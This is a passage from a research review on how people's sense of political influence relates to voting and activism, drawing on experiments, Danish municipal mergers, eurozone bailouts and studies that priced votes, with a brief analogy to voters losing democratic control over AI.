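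The study's public registration, *The Inflation Reduction Act and Stories for Political Advocacy*, listed letters to Congress and donations as the two main measures of action. The researchers added the march map later. The cartoon therefore changed one of the two actions they had originally planned to focus on. The action with the largest percentage increase was the one Annie takes in the film.

Participants might have given generously because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. To check, Page and colleagues surveyed them again one to four days later, using a different researcher's account and describing the survey as one about political activity in general. No one indicated noticing the connection. The cartoon's effect on efficacy was smaller, at 0.2 standard deviations on a different set of questions, but still clear. Donations to climate groups were 16 percent higher.

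Viewers of the cartoon also gave more to groups that lobby for other causes, including one that promotes free-market policies. They may have come to believe that lobbying works in general, or the cartoon may have put them in a generous mood.

### Separating efficacy from emotion

A generous mood could plausibly explain the donations, because the cartoon affected emotions as strongly as beliefs. When Page and colleagues asked participants how they felt right after the videos, those who had seen the cartoon reported more motivation (by 0.60 standard deviations) and more hope or strength (by 0.52). They were also sadder, angrier and less anxious. The cartoon also slightly increased their worry about climate change and their desire for the government to do more, which could lead people to donate even if they didn't feel more influential.

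Suppose that only efficacy and motivation mattered. If x is the extra donation from one standard deviation of efficacy, and y is the extra donation from one of motivation, the average increase of $2.88 gives:

0.51x + 0.60y = 2.88

Many values of x and y satisfy this equation. Efficacy could explain the whole increase (x = $5.65, y = 0), motivation could explain all of it (x = 0, y = $4.80), or each could explain half. The experiment shows that the cartoon raised donations, but it can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone who received the boost to efficacy also received the one to motivation.

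Page and colleagues tried to separate the role of efficacy from that of motivation and related emotions statistically. The cartoon's apparent effect on action shrank substantially when they compared people with the same efficacy, or people with the same level of motivation and related emotions. It shrank most when they held both constant. They call this evidence only suggestive, because people were randomly assigned to see the cartoon but not to feel influential afterward, and those who did feel influential may have been more inclined to donate in the first place.

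The news about the climate law raised efficacy and changed no action, but this does not settle whether efficacy affects action, because the increase was only 0.07 standard deviations. Even if efficacy explained the cartoon's whole effect, an increase that small would raise donations by only about 40 cents, which is probably too little to detect in a study of this size. The news also made people calmer and happier and reduced their desire for further government action on climate. Either change could have canceled out a small benefit from higher efficacy.

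*Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports on 17 attempts to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 American adults. The most successful stirred both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride.

### Telling voters that a race is close

Another way to change people's sense of influence is to change their estimate of p in the voting equation, the probability that one vote decides the result. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed some people polls suggesting a close race and others polls suggesting a less close one. The polls changed how close people thought the election was, but their turnout did not depend on this belief. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout.

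The result is more surprising because participants overestimated the chance of a very close election. If a voter has a realistic estimate of p, her chance of deciding the election, then hearing that the race is close adds almost nothing to the value of her vote, and we shouldn't expect her to respond. But suppose she thinks p has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and her candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to her. The expected benefit of her vote, pB, then rises from $1 to $10. If people made this calculation, some of them should have changed their minds about voting.

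By contrast, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that describing elections as closer raised turnout, and by more than an ordinary reminder to vote did. In seven states, they used a telephone message that told some people that a whole class of elections was decided by fewer votes, and others that it was decided by more. They described a whole class because news about a particular race can change other beliefs too. A voter who hears that the race for governor is close might infer, for example, that both candidates are strong.

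These findings are hard to reconcile fully. Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how the polls changed people's beliefs. A close race could raise turnout only slightly, or the effect could depend on how people hear that the race is close.

Neither experiment tests external efficacy, because a voter can think her ballot might decide the election and still expect the winner to ignore her.

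### Reporting a second pothole

People can see the results of some political acts for themselves. FixMyStreet, a British website, forwards people's reports of potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to the local council. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017) examined 399,364 reports that 154,957 people sent between 2007 and 2013. At least half of these people sent only one report, while one user sent 2,108.

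The researchers wanted to know whether people who got a problem fixed would report another. They used the voting equation without its duty term, R = pB − C, where p is now the chance that a report gets the problem fixed. A person who sees the council repair her street should raise her estimate of p and be more willing to report again. Reporting a pothole tests this better than voting does because one person's report can succeed even if nobody else reports the problem.

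Simply comparing users whose first problem was marked as fixed with those whose problem wasn't would exaggerate the effect, because users themselves recorded about four-fifths of the repairs, and those who return to the website to do so are already unusually active. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. For the remaining users, they looked at whether the council or another user had marked the problem as fixed within 35 days, and whether the person who reported it sent another report between then and the end of the year.

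An estimated 18.2 percent of people reported again after a repair, compared with 11.6 percent without one, an increase of 57 percent. Among 1,000 people whose first problem gets fixed, 182 would report again, but 116 of them would have done so anyway, so the repair accounts for only 66. The first repair had only a small effect on how many reports people sent over the following year.

The repairs weren't assigned at random, and Sjoberg and colleagues say they can't strictly estimate cause and effect. People who write clearer reports may get faster repairs and also be more committed to reporting. The researchers controlled for differences between councils and for whether the first report included a photo, which they treated as a sign of commitment. Controlling for 187 detailed categories of problem barely changed the result, so the people who came back probably hadn't just reported easier problems.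 The researchers didn't measure how influential users felt, so they could only infer the role of that feeling from users' behavior.

Election dates provide better evidence about cause because residents don't choose them. Dipoppa and Grossman (2020), in *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation*, found that in the months before local elections, English councils dealt faster with FixMyStreet reports of potholes and other local problems, and residents sent more reports. The increase in reports came mainly from the more responsive districts, which suggests that residents were reacting to a better chance of getting something fixed, rather than just paying more attention to local problems because an election was near.

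### The size of the effects in each direction

The cartoon experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a sense of influence could affect action. The last column below shows how much each action would rise for each standard deviation increase in efficacy, if the cartoon worked only by raising efficacy.

| Action | Share without the cartoon | Change with the cartoon | Implied change per standard deviation |
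|---|---|---|---|
| Donating to a climate group | about 50% | +5 points | about 10 points |
| Opening the map of marches | about 8% | +4.3 points | about 8 points |
| Clicking through to email Congress | 15% | none detected, at most +2.3 points | at most 4.5 points |

Emotions probably explain part of the measured effects, so the true effects of efficacy on donations and interest in marches are likely smaller. Even the largest figure is modest. If efficacy affects turnout on a similar scale, growing dislike of the other party could easily outweigh a large fall in efficacy, as may have happened in the United States after 2000.

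The evidence that participation affects efficacy comes mostly from panel studies, which support the effect fairly consistently but may overstate it. Their results also differ on which kind of efficacy changes, so the size of the effect is harder to estimate.

Both effects could operate at once, creating a downward spiral in which people feel less influential, participate less, and then feel even less influential. With effects of this size, the spiral would soon stop. Suppose a fall of one standard deviation in efficacy lowers participation by 0.15 standard deviations, and a fall of one standard deviation in participation lowers efficacy by 0.3, which is probably an overestimate. An initial fall of one standard deviation in efficacy would then cause a second fall of 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. Each later fall would be smaller still, and the total would be about 1.05 standard deviations.

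A longer decline would need something else to keep pushing efficacy down, such as a government that responds less as fewer people take part. A council that receives fewer complaints might cut its repair crew, and residents who then wait months for a repair would have good reason to stop complaining.

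## When a vote decides less: Danish municipal mergers and eurozone bailouts

A government can answer every complaint and still become less responsive to a citizen, because her vote can come to count for less while her legal right to vote stays the same. Her share of the vote may shrink, as when her town of 7,000 people joins a municipality of 55,000. Her vote may also decide fewer things, as when the town keeps its own council but the council has to follow a budget that its lenders wrote.

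In the voting equation, R = pB − C + D, a smaller share lowers p, the chance that a person's vote decides the election. A smaller scope lowers B, how much the result matters to that person. The equation multiplies p by B, so halving either one reduces R, the reward of voting, by the same amount, though real voters may not treat the two losses alike.

### A smaller share: Denmark's 2007 reform

In 2007 Denmark cut the number of its municipalities from 271 to 98. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew report in *The organization of the local welfare state* that 239 of the old municipalities merged into 66 new ones, while the other 32 stayed as they were. Danish municipalities run schools, childcare and care for the elderly, so their councils' decisions affect daily life. In 2006, 128 municipalities had fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. By 2009 only four did, and the average population was above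 55,000.

Lassen and Serritzlew (2010), in *Kommunalreformen og lokalpolitisk effektivitetsfølelse*, give several reasons why living in a larger municipality might make people feel less able to take part. The smallest municipalities had almost five councillors per 1,000 inhabitants and the larger ones fewer than 0.5, so people in large municipalities face about ten times as much competition for seats and attention. Personal connections to councillors are also rarer. If everyone has 20 close acquaintances, a resident of one of the smallest municipalities almost certainly knows a councillor or knows someone who does, but in a municipality of 50,000 the chance is about 20 percent. Independent local lists, which often form around a single issue or village, hold about a third of council seats in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people and none in those with more than 100,000.

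Earlier studies compared residents of large and small municipalities and reached conflicting results. One difficulty is that people choose where to live. If people who enjoy local politics tend to move to small towns, small towns will seem to make their residents more confident even if size has no effect. The Danish mergers changed the size of people's municipalities without requiring anyone to move.

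In *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (2011), Lassen and Serritzlew used residents of the unchanged municipalities as a comparison group:

effect of merging = change in merged municipalities − change in unchanged municipalities

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country, including the new tasks the reform gave to every municipality. If, to use invented figures, average efficacy fell by 1 point where municipalities merged and rose by 0.3 where they didn't, the estimated effect of merging would be −1.3 points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the mergers.

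The data came from surveys of 2,763 people in 2001, before anyone had planned the reform, and 1,233 people about a year after it took effect. Five questions measured internal efficacy on a scale from 5 to 25. They covered, for example, whether respondents felt well qualified to take part in municipal politics and whether they thought they could do as good a job on the council as most other people.

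Lassen and Serritzlew estimated that merging lowered internal efficacy by 1.3 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to roughly the 38th percentile. But the simple subtraction gives a fall of only about 0.75 points, and the estimate rises to 1.3 when they also match residents of merged municipalities with similar people elsewhere.

Efficacy fell further where the population had grown more, and residents of the unchanged municipalities lived through the reform too. Confusion about new offices and rules would not obviously produce that pattern.

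It is less clear that people were reacting to a smaller share of the vote. The survey questions are about competence, and residents could feel less competent after a merger without thinking about how much their ballots count. A merger replaces arguments about a school that everyone knows with arguments about twenty schools that most people have never seen, which may be harder to follow.

*Strukturreformen udfordrer nærdemokratiet* (2009), a report by KREVI, a Danish institute that evaluated local government, found that trust in local politics also fell, and that both trust and efficacy fell more in municipalities that had grown more. KREVI and the two researchers used the same surveys, so the report does not independently confirm the fall in efficacy.

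### Who lost confidence, and where they lived

Lassen and Serritzlew also found that people over 35 lost significantly more efficacy than younger people. The estimated loss was larger for men than women, for private-sector than public-sector employees, and for people without higher education than those with it, but these differences could be due to chance.

Men and older people started with more confidence, so their larger losses narrowed the gaps by sex and age. The gap by education probably widened. *Size and Equal Opportunity in the Democratic Process* (Lassen 2011) therefore found no systematic rise in inequality. The small loss among young people may not be good news, since they already had low scores and may have paid little attention to the reform.

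Where people lived may have mattered more than how much their municipality's population grew. *The Effects of Sub-National Government Consolidations* (Høst, 2021) separated population growth from the relocation of local administration to a single town. Relocation, rather than population growth, explained the changes in people's confidence in local politicians and institutions and in their attachment to their municipality. The gap in these attitudes between the new center and the outlying areas grew by as much as the distance between an average resident and someone at the 20th percentile. That is more than twice the gap between people who left school early and people with a master's degree.

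A smaller share of the vote could still explain the gap between the central town and outlying villages, even though all voters have equal shares after a merger, because villagers lose more. If a town of 40,000 absorbs a municipality of 6,000, each townsperson's share barely changes, while each villager's falls to about an eighth of what it was. The villagers also lose their town hall. Because the two losses usually go together, separating their effects depends heavily on the statistical model. Both findings could also be right, since Høst measured confidence in politicians and attachment to the community, while Lassen and Serritzlew measured people's confidence in themselves.

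The mergers seem to have had little effect on turnout. In their study of Danish local elections after the reform, Bhatti and Hansen note that the commission that prepared it expected only modest effects on participation. Blom-Hansen and colleagues review later research and report that larger municipalities had lower turnout, less trust that politicians respond and less satisfaction with local democracy, but that the effects were mostly limited, especially in the long term. They also cite foreign research with similar conclusions, including a study of Finnish mergers.

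None of this shows whether Danes would give up a small share of the vote more readily than a large one. There is slight evidence that people value having their own council. In December 2015, clear majorities in both Holstebro and Struer, two municipalities in western Denmark, voted against merging. But these voters may have been protecting their schools or tax rates rather than their influence.

### A smaller scope: markets and lenders

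A national government can lose control over policy even when each voter's share of the vote stays the same. Investors may move their money abroad if it raises taxes, or lenders may demand spending cuts in return for a loan. If every party would have to follow much the same policy in office, voters have less reason to care which one wins.

In the voting equation, a lower B can't explain a large fall in turnout if people estimate p realistically. In a national election, pB is then worth only a fraction of a cent, so halving B makes almost no difference.

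The loss could still matter if people overestimate p, or if their sense of duty, D, depends on elections deciding something. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Why vote when you cannot choose*, considers the second possibility, which comes from earlier work by the political scientist Nils Steiner. People who feel a duty to vote because elections choose a country's policies may feel less obliged when those policies are already fixed.

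Comparisons between countries fit the argument. Democratic Audit's *Economic globalisation reduces electoral turnout* (2015) summarizes a study of 23 wealthy countries from 1970 to 2007, which found that international capital flows lowered turnout more than trade did. Investors can withdraw money much faster than companies can rearrange their trade, so their threats to leave constrain governments more.

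### Room for maneuver in Britain in 2001

Steiner (2014), in *Economic Globalisation, the Perceived Room to Manoeuvre of National Governments*, tested the argument on individual voters. He chose the British election of 2001 because Tony Blair's Labour government had often told voters that global competition limited its options. Turnout was 59 percent, 12 points lower than in 1997.

A survey asked about 2,330 people how much influence British governments have on Britain's economy "in today's worldwide economy". Nearly half chose one of the two lowest answers, "hardly any" or "not very much". Steiner estimated that people who answered "a great deal" were about 11 percentage points more likely to report voting than similar people who answered "hardly any", and about 15 points more likely to think that it makes a great deal of difference who wins.

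Both gaps were larger among people on the left and in the center. The gap in reported voting was 15 points among them and 5 points on the right, though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense if global markets mainly rule out left-wing policies such as high taxes on companies.

The 11-point figure comes from about 1,400 respondents who placed themselves on a left-right scale. In the full sample, the link with voting was weaker and not statistically significant by the usual standard. The survey also relies on self-reports, and 77 percent said they had voted, far more than actually did. Some non-voters may have said government has little influence because it gave them a respectable reason for staying home.

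Even if the estimate is correct, it explains only part of the fall in turnout. There were four possible answers, so moving down by one is a third of the full range. If everyone in Britain had moved down by one answer between 1997 and 2001, turnout would have fallen by about 4 points, compared with the actual fall of 12.

### Turnout in the bailed-out countries

The eurozone debt crisis narrowed governments' choices much more abruptly. Between 2010 and 2013, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus agreed to spending cuts and economic reforms in return for European loans. Italy made similar changes at the European Central Bank's urging, to qualify for help if it needed it. Voters could replace their government, but the new one inherited the same terms and was bound by some of the changes already made. In 2011, for example, Spain amended its constitution to limit deficits and public debt.

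Häusermann, Kurer and Wüest (2018), in *Participation in hard times*, list how turnout changed between the last election before the crisis and later ones:

| Country | Before the crisis | Later elections |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 74% | 63% (January 2015), 56% (September 2015) |
| Cyprus | 89% | 79% |
| Italy | 84% | 75% |
| Spain | 76% | 69% |
| Portugal | 64% | 60% |

Turnout was also falling in countries without bailouts, so these figures overstate the effect. Turnbull-Dugarte compared five countries under European intervention (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain) with ten other Western European countries, subtracting one group's change in turnout from the other's, as the Danish researchers did. Turnout fell by 5.7 percentage points more in the countries under intervention.

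He then analyzed the European Social Survey, which interviews people across the continent every two years. Among roughly 114,000 respondents, living under intervention lowered the probability that a person reported voting by about 5 percentage points. The drop appeared among people on the left and in the center but not clearly among those on the right, whose parties often favored the policies the lenders required. It was also limited to people with more than about eleven years of education.

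Häusermann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared people by education in 28 countries between 2006 and 2012. They judged how constrained each government was from its deficit, the interest rate on its debt and whether it was under a bailout program. The most educated people were at least 10 percentage points more likely to vote than the least educated where governments faced little constraint, but education made no difference where constraint was severe. They argue that it takes some knowledge of economics to see how little a new government will be able to change.

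Their figures on external efficacy, or how responsive people thought government was, support this reading. In the least constrained countries, more educated respondents scored 4.98 on a ten-point scale and less educated respondents scored 4.57. In the most constrained countries, the more educated scored lower than the less educated, at 2.75 compared with 3.06.

Two findings cast doubt on the claim that the educated withdrew more than others. In the countries that the crisis hit hardest, reported turnout fell by 7 points among the highly educated and by 8.5 points among everyone else. Vowles, Hellwig and Kweon tested the claim in a conference paper on the wealthy democracies from the early 1990s to 2015 and found instead that government debt depressed turnout among the young, the less educated and people on lower incomes.

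Another problem is that the European Social Survey asks whether people voted in the last national election, which may have taken place before the bailout. Greeks who answered the 2010 round, for example, had last elected a parliament in October 2009, months before their country's first bailout. Turnbull-Dugarte's comparison of official turnout doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence for an effect of about 5 points.

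The effect may not last. Schraff and Schimmelfennig (2019), in *Eurozone bailouts and national democracy*, compared each bailed-out country with a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what would have happened without a bailout. They found that bailouts lowered turnout and satisfaction with democracy, but that the effects varied greatly between countries and disappeared after several years.

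### Hardship, anger and similar parties

The bailed-out countries also suffered mass unemployment and falling wages, which could have kept people from voting regardless of how much influence they had. *Acute financial hardship and voter turnout* shows that poverty can do this. It examines German elections since 1945, using quirks in the calendar of bank working days that leave some people short of money at irregular times. Turnout fell when money was short, and intentions to vote fell especially among the working poor.

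Hardship is a weaker explanation for the fall among educated Europeans, who were much less likely to lose their jobs. Turnbull-Dugarte's estimate also stayed at 5 points when he accounted for changes in unemployment or for the government's deficit. But national unemployment figures are a crude measure of hardship, because they don't capture a teacher's pay cut or the strain on a father whose adult son has moved back home. Hardship probably explains part of the fall, particularly among poorer voters.

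Anger at the government is harder to rule out. Angry people would normally vote against whoever was in office, and many did turn to new parties such as Podemos in Spain. Voters seem to take outside constraints into account when they assign blame. *Voting in open economies*, which covers elections in 75 countries over 27 years, found that a government's popularity depended less on economic performance in countries more exposed to world markets. Still, someone angry at every party may stay home. Häusermann and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a voter who calmly concludes that the election won't change much from one who is disgusted with politics.

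Similarity between the parties, which can make choosing between them pointless, does not seem to explain these results fully. Steiner's estimate barely changed when he compared people who saw equally large differences between Labour and the Conservatives. During the eurozone crisis, new parties widened the choice on the ballot in several countries, and Häusermann and colleagues' results held after accounting for how far apart the parties were. But this similarity is hard to separate fully from a loss of scope. Spain's Socialist government adopted spending cuts in 2010 under European pressure, so the constraint itself made the main left-wing party more like its rivals.

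Elected governments can also hand power to unelected people at home. *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation* (Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta, 2025) covers 20 Western European countries since 1945 and reports lower turnout where independent experts held a larger share of cabinet posts. Parties tend to appoint such experts when they are already losing voters' trust, so some voters may have been alienated before the appointments.

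### Greece's referendum of 2015

Greece shows that people will still vote when their government has very little room to act, if the vote is about those limits. In January 2015, Greeks elected Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end the spending cuts. That July, the Syriza government held a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. About 62 percent of voters took part, nearly as many as in January, and more than 60 percent of them rejected the terms.

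The government then signed a deal with harsher conditions than the ones voters had rejected. Turnbull-Dugarte treats the episode as an extreme case of people voting without being able to choose. Turnout at the next election, in September, was 7 points lower than in January.

The timing suggests that being overruled discouraged people more than the original constraint had. But the September vote was Greeks' third in nine months, and some may have been tired of voting. More than half of registered voters still took part.

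### A state without control of AI and a vote shared by billions

A state that no longer controlled AI would resemble Greece under its lenders. Its citizens would keep their full share of the vote, but the government they elected could decide little about AI or its effects on their work. A global vote on AI would be more like a very large Danish municipal merger. The decision might bind every AI company worldwide, but each voter would share it with more than 5 billion other adults.

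The Danish results are hard to apply to larger votes. Part of what people lost in the mergers was a personal connection to someone on the council, and few people have such a connection to a national politician. Denmark's parliament has 179 members for about 6 million people. By Lassen and Serritzlew's method, the chance that a Dane knows a member, or knows someone who does, is about 1 percent. Moving from a national to a global vote would remove much less of this connection than moving from a village to a large municipality. It could still make politics feel more foreign and harder to follow.

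American elections suggest that people will accept a tiny share of a decision if its scope is large enough. A voter has a much larger share in choosing her member of the House of Representatives than in choosing the president. Yet turnout was about 20 points higher in 2020, a presidential year, than in the 2022 midterms. Presidential campaigns also get more publicity and funding, but that is partly because the office is so powerful.

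A larger electorate can also help voters regain control over issues that a smaller one can't handle alone. A town can't regulate a multinational company, and a single country may be unable to regulate AI if developers can move elsewhere. Citizens might then have to decide whether a more effective decision is worth having a much smaller say in it.

Losing control of AI could also be less visible than a bailout. Greeks and Spaniards knew that lenders were setting policy because the negotiations were in the news for years. If a government loses control of AI gradually, without signing a formal agreement, many voters may not notice, and turnout could stay high while elections decide less and less.

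## What people would accept to give up a vote

Turnout doesn't measure how much nonvoters would mind losing their votes. One way to find out is to offer them money for their votes. According to the voting equation, R = pB − C + D, someone who plans to vote should give up her vote for any sum above R. Someone whose R is negative plans to stay home anyway, so she should accept even one euro. If she turns down €50, she must value something the equation leaves out.

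### Buying real votes in Germany

Several days before the German parliamentary election of October 16, 1994, Güth and Weck-Hannemann (1997), in *Do people care about democracy?*, offered university students cash for their voting documents. Since one vote almost never changes the result of a national election, the researchers reasoned that a student who refused a substantial sum probably cared about something besides the result.

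People who name a price usually ask for more than they would accept. Güth and Weck-Hannemann therefore used a pricing method that rewards honest answers. In the standard version, each person states the lowest price she would take, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps what she has.

Suppose a student's vote is worth €40 to her. If she asks for €60 and the price drawn is €50, she misses a sale she would have wanted. If she asks for €20 and the price drawn is €30, she has to sell for less than the vote is worth to her. She avoids both mistakes by asking for €40, because her answer affects only whether she sells, not how much she receives.

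Economists disagree about how accurate the method is. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested it by letting people sell a virtual object whose value everyone knew, and found it qualitatively accurate. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing how much different people value a vote than for putting an exact price on one.

A student who refuses to sell their vote may simply be planning to vote and looking forward to it, so a refusal is hard to interpret on its own. In *The Value of the Right to Vote*, Tontrup and Morton (2015) compared refusals with turnout. They offered people money to give up their voting rights in a real election, and significantly more people refused than later voted. Some people therefore turned down money for a right they didn't use.

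Some participants may have meant to vote and never got around to it. But participants were also more willing to take money for not voting than for giving up the right to vote. Either way they would cast no ballot, so they seem to have valued the right separately from using it. Tontrup and Morton call this "rights utility" and conclude that low turnout is not a sign of apathy about democracy.

Part of that value could be practical. If someone who agrees to abstain can still change her mind and forgo the money, she keeps an option that someone who sells the right to vote loses. If there is a 20 percent chance that she will later want to vote, and voting would then be worth €30 to her, that option is worth €6, even if she has no attachment to the right itself.

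People also tend to ask more for things they own than they would pay to get them. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) found this for lottery tickets in surveys of 4,000 American adults. Since the tendency appears even for things nobody considers sacred, it may partly explain a high asking price for a vote. *Loss Aversion for the Value of Voting Rights* (Saito, 2021) applies the comparison between buying and selling prices to votes. Some people may also refuse to sell because it feels shameful, however much or little they value their vote.

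### Paying non-voters to vote

Tontrup and Morton also reversed the offer and paid students to vote for the student parliament at the University of Münster, where turnout was normally about 20 percent. *Exploring the Value of Voting Rights* (2011) describes a plan to recruit 100 students and make the offer to half of them. Each of these 50 students would name a sum between €0 and €10 for which they would commit to voting, or a higher sum if they didn't want to take part. A random draw would again set the price. The payment would not depend on how they voted, and the researchers would never learn their names.

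Tontrup and Morton's *Abstinence is Not Indifference* reports that 95 percent of the students voted when given the offer. Most of the usual non-voters evidently had no strong objection to voting, since a few euros were enough to get them to vote. Making voting easier may not have the same effect. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of turnout research, argues that some people would still not vote even if every direct burden of voting were removed.

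The researchers also tested what students knew about the election. Students learned significantly more before voting, including those who would not have voted without the money. Those who had put a higher value on their voting right beforehand tended to improve more. Students could have collected the money by marking a ballot at random.

This is good evidence that many non-voters take voting seriously once they are going to do it, but weaker evidence that they would miss the right to vote. A person who has to serve on a jury may listen carefully to the witnesses and still wish the court had picked someone else.

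### Hypothetical offers

The most widely quoted prices for a vote come from New York University. In October 2007, a journalism class surveyed more than 3,000 students there, according to The Eagle's *Students would give up voting rights for free tuition, NYU poll finds* (2007). Quateman's *Most NYU Students Say Their Vote Has A Price* reports that 20 percent would trade their vote in the next presidential election for an iPod touch, which then cost about $300, and 66 percent would trade it for free tuition. Half would give up the right to vote forever for $1 million.

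A third of the students would not give up one vote for tuition worth more than $30,000 in New York, where the presidential race is rarely close. Half would not give up voting for the rest of their lives in exchange for $1 million, which is about $67,000 per election for a student who can expect to vote in 15 more presidential elections. Even so, journalists mostly treated these answers as a sign that students don't care about voting.

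Quateman reports that 90 percent of the students who would sell their vote still considered voting very or somewhat important. According to Truthdig's *A Vote for an iPod*, 70 percent of those who would take the tuition believed that one vote can make a difference. The share among all students was almost exactly the same, so doubts about the power of a single vote don't seem to explain who would sell.

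No one actually offered these students any money, so they could refuse to look principled, or accept as a joke, without consequence. A student who ticked a box for an iPod might hesitate to hand her voting papers to a stranger, and one who ticked "no" might reconsider with a check for $30,000 in front of her. Hypothetical answers could therefore overstate or understate students' willingness to give up their vote, and the experiments in Germany are more informative even though the sums were smaller.

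Just before the November 2016 election, a more representative survey asked 1,000 American adults about selling their votes. It described a campaign worker offering $25 for a vote for a particular candidate for Congress. If the respondent refused, the offer rose in steps to $1,000. A separate question asked for the lowest sum the respondent would take to vote for a particular presidential candidate.

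| Offer | Would sell a vote for Congress at this price or less | Would sell a vote for president at this price or less |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| $100 | 19.8% | 10.4% |
| $500 | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| $1,000 | 32.1% | 28.5% |

About two-thirds of Americans would refuse $1,000 to give up their vote for president, and about two-thirds would refuse it for their vote for Congress. At lower prices, they were more reluctant to sell their vote for president than their vote for Congress, although a single vote is far more likely to decide a congressional race. This fits the American turnout figures, which suggest that people care more about the scope of a decision than about their share of it. However, the two questions had different formats, which may explain some of the gap.

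These sellers would still cast a ballot. Some may have expected to prefer the candidate who was paying, or planned to take the money and vote as they liked. The figures therefore probably overstate how many people would give up their vote for the same sum.

In a follow-up survey of 1,206 Americans, recruited online the day before the 2018 midterms, people who felt less influential were more willing to sell their vote. Respondents rated an old statement from the Michigan duty scale, that so many others vote in national elections that "it doesn't matter much to me whether I vote or not". For each step toward agreement on a five-point scale, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to sell a vote for Congress for $25, and about 10 points more likely to sell it for $1,000 or less.

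Overall, 10 percent would sell for $25 and 42 percent for $1,000 or less. If the relationship is a straight line, this allows a rough estimate for people at each end of the scale:

| | Would sell for $25 | Would sell for $1,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree that their vote doesn't matter | 6% | 32% |
| Strongly agree that their vote doesn't matter | 22% | 73% |

People who think their vote doesn't matter seem to value it less, but most would still refuse to give it up for $25. The survey can't show that feeling powerless makes people accept less money for their vote. The statement also mixes influence with duty, so some people may have agreed with it only because they felt no obligation to vote.

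People who expected to vote in 2018 were less likely than others to sell their vote for $25, but there was no clear difference at higher prices. Whether people use their vote is therefore only loosely related to how much they value it, as in Tontrup and Morton's experiment.

### The value of making a decision oneself

A person may value a vote because she likes having a part in decisions, whatever their results. This is hard to measure separately from the value of the results, because someone with control usually gets better results too. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to separate the two.

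In one experiment, one person in each pair had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The holder could keep this right or pass it to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort she would require from her partner to pass it on.

At exactly that minimum, she should find keeping control and giving it up equally attractive. Each choice is also a gamble with known payoffs and a known chance of success. The researchers later offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to her. If she cared only about payoffs, the two amounts would be equal.

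On average, participants gave up control only for a gamble worth about 17 percent more than the one they got by keeping it. If keeping control gave a participant a gamble worth 100 points, she insisted on one worth about 117 points before letting her partner decide. The extra 17 points show how much she valued control for its own sake.

But Bartling and colleagues gave one person full control over the project, whereas a voter shares control with millions of others. People may value being in charge without valuing such a small part in a decision.

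### Being heard when the decision is already made

People can also value a say because someone listens to them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether people value a say even when it has no influence. Students worked on a task, and the experimenter set their goal. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others gave it only after hearing that the decision was final, and a third group had no chance to speak.

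Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as the fairest. Those who spoke afterward could no longer change the goal, but they still rated the procedure as fairer than students who never spoke. Psychologists call this the voice effect. One explanation is that a hearing shows people that the group respects them as members.

But the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues reported in 1979 that people who had a chance to state their views could end up more dissatisfied with a bad outcome than people who had no such chance. They called this the frustration effect. People who spoke and got nothing may conclude that those in charge heard them and didn't care, while people who never had a say can blame the rules.

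The effect of speaking at a hearing depends largely on whether the hearing seems sincere. Speaking tends to make a decision feel fairer, even to people who lose, when they believe the decision-maker considered their views. It is more likely to frustrate people when the outcome is plainly bad, when others say it is unfair, or when they suspect the hearing was for show. In a 1988 review of the research, Lind and Tom Tyler judged this frustration effect to be fairly rare.

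Frustration may be more common in politics than laboratory studies make it look, because a student in an experiment usually speaks once and goes home, while citizens can watch a government ignore them for years and compare their experiences with other people's. Greece's 2015 referendum had most of the conditions for frustration, because the government publicly overrode the voters.

The voice effect also concerns how fair a procedure seems, not how much people would give up to keep it. The students in Lind and colleagues' experiment never had to choose between speaking and being paid.

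### Duty without influence

Many people vote because they think they should. In *Civic Duty and Voter Turnout*, Blais and Achen (2019) found that people who considered voting a duty turned out at high rates whether or not they cared much who won. Among those who considered it a choice, people with strong preferences were much more likely to vote than people without them.

Duty may not keep powerless people voting as it does indifferent ones, although the voting equation implies that it should. Blais and Achen measured how much people cared about the result, not how much influence they thought they had. Someone who doesn't mind which party wins may still believe that elections matter, and her sense of duty may depend on that belief.

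An earlier experiment suggests that a sense of duty to vote can weaken. During Canada's 1993 election campaign, André Blais and Robert Young gave some university students a short talk about why voting seems irrational when one vote almost never decides an election. Turnout was about 7 percentage points lower among students who heard it. The talk barely changed their views on their chance of deciding the election, the burden of voting or the importance of the result. It seems to have lowered turnout by weakening their sense of duty, perhaps because it taught them to think about voting in terms of personal benefit.

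Simple reminders have less effect. In the 2018 American survey, telling people to do their civic duty, or that their vote might make the difference, did not change their willingness to sell it.

### Habit, social pressure and votes with no effect

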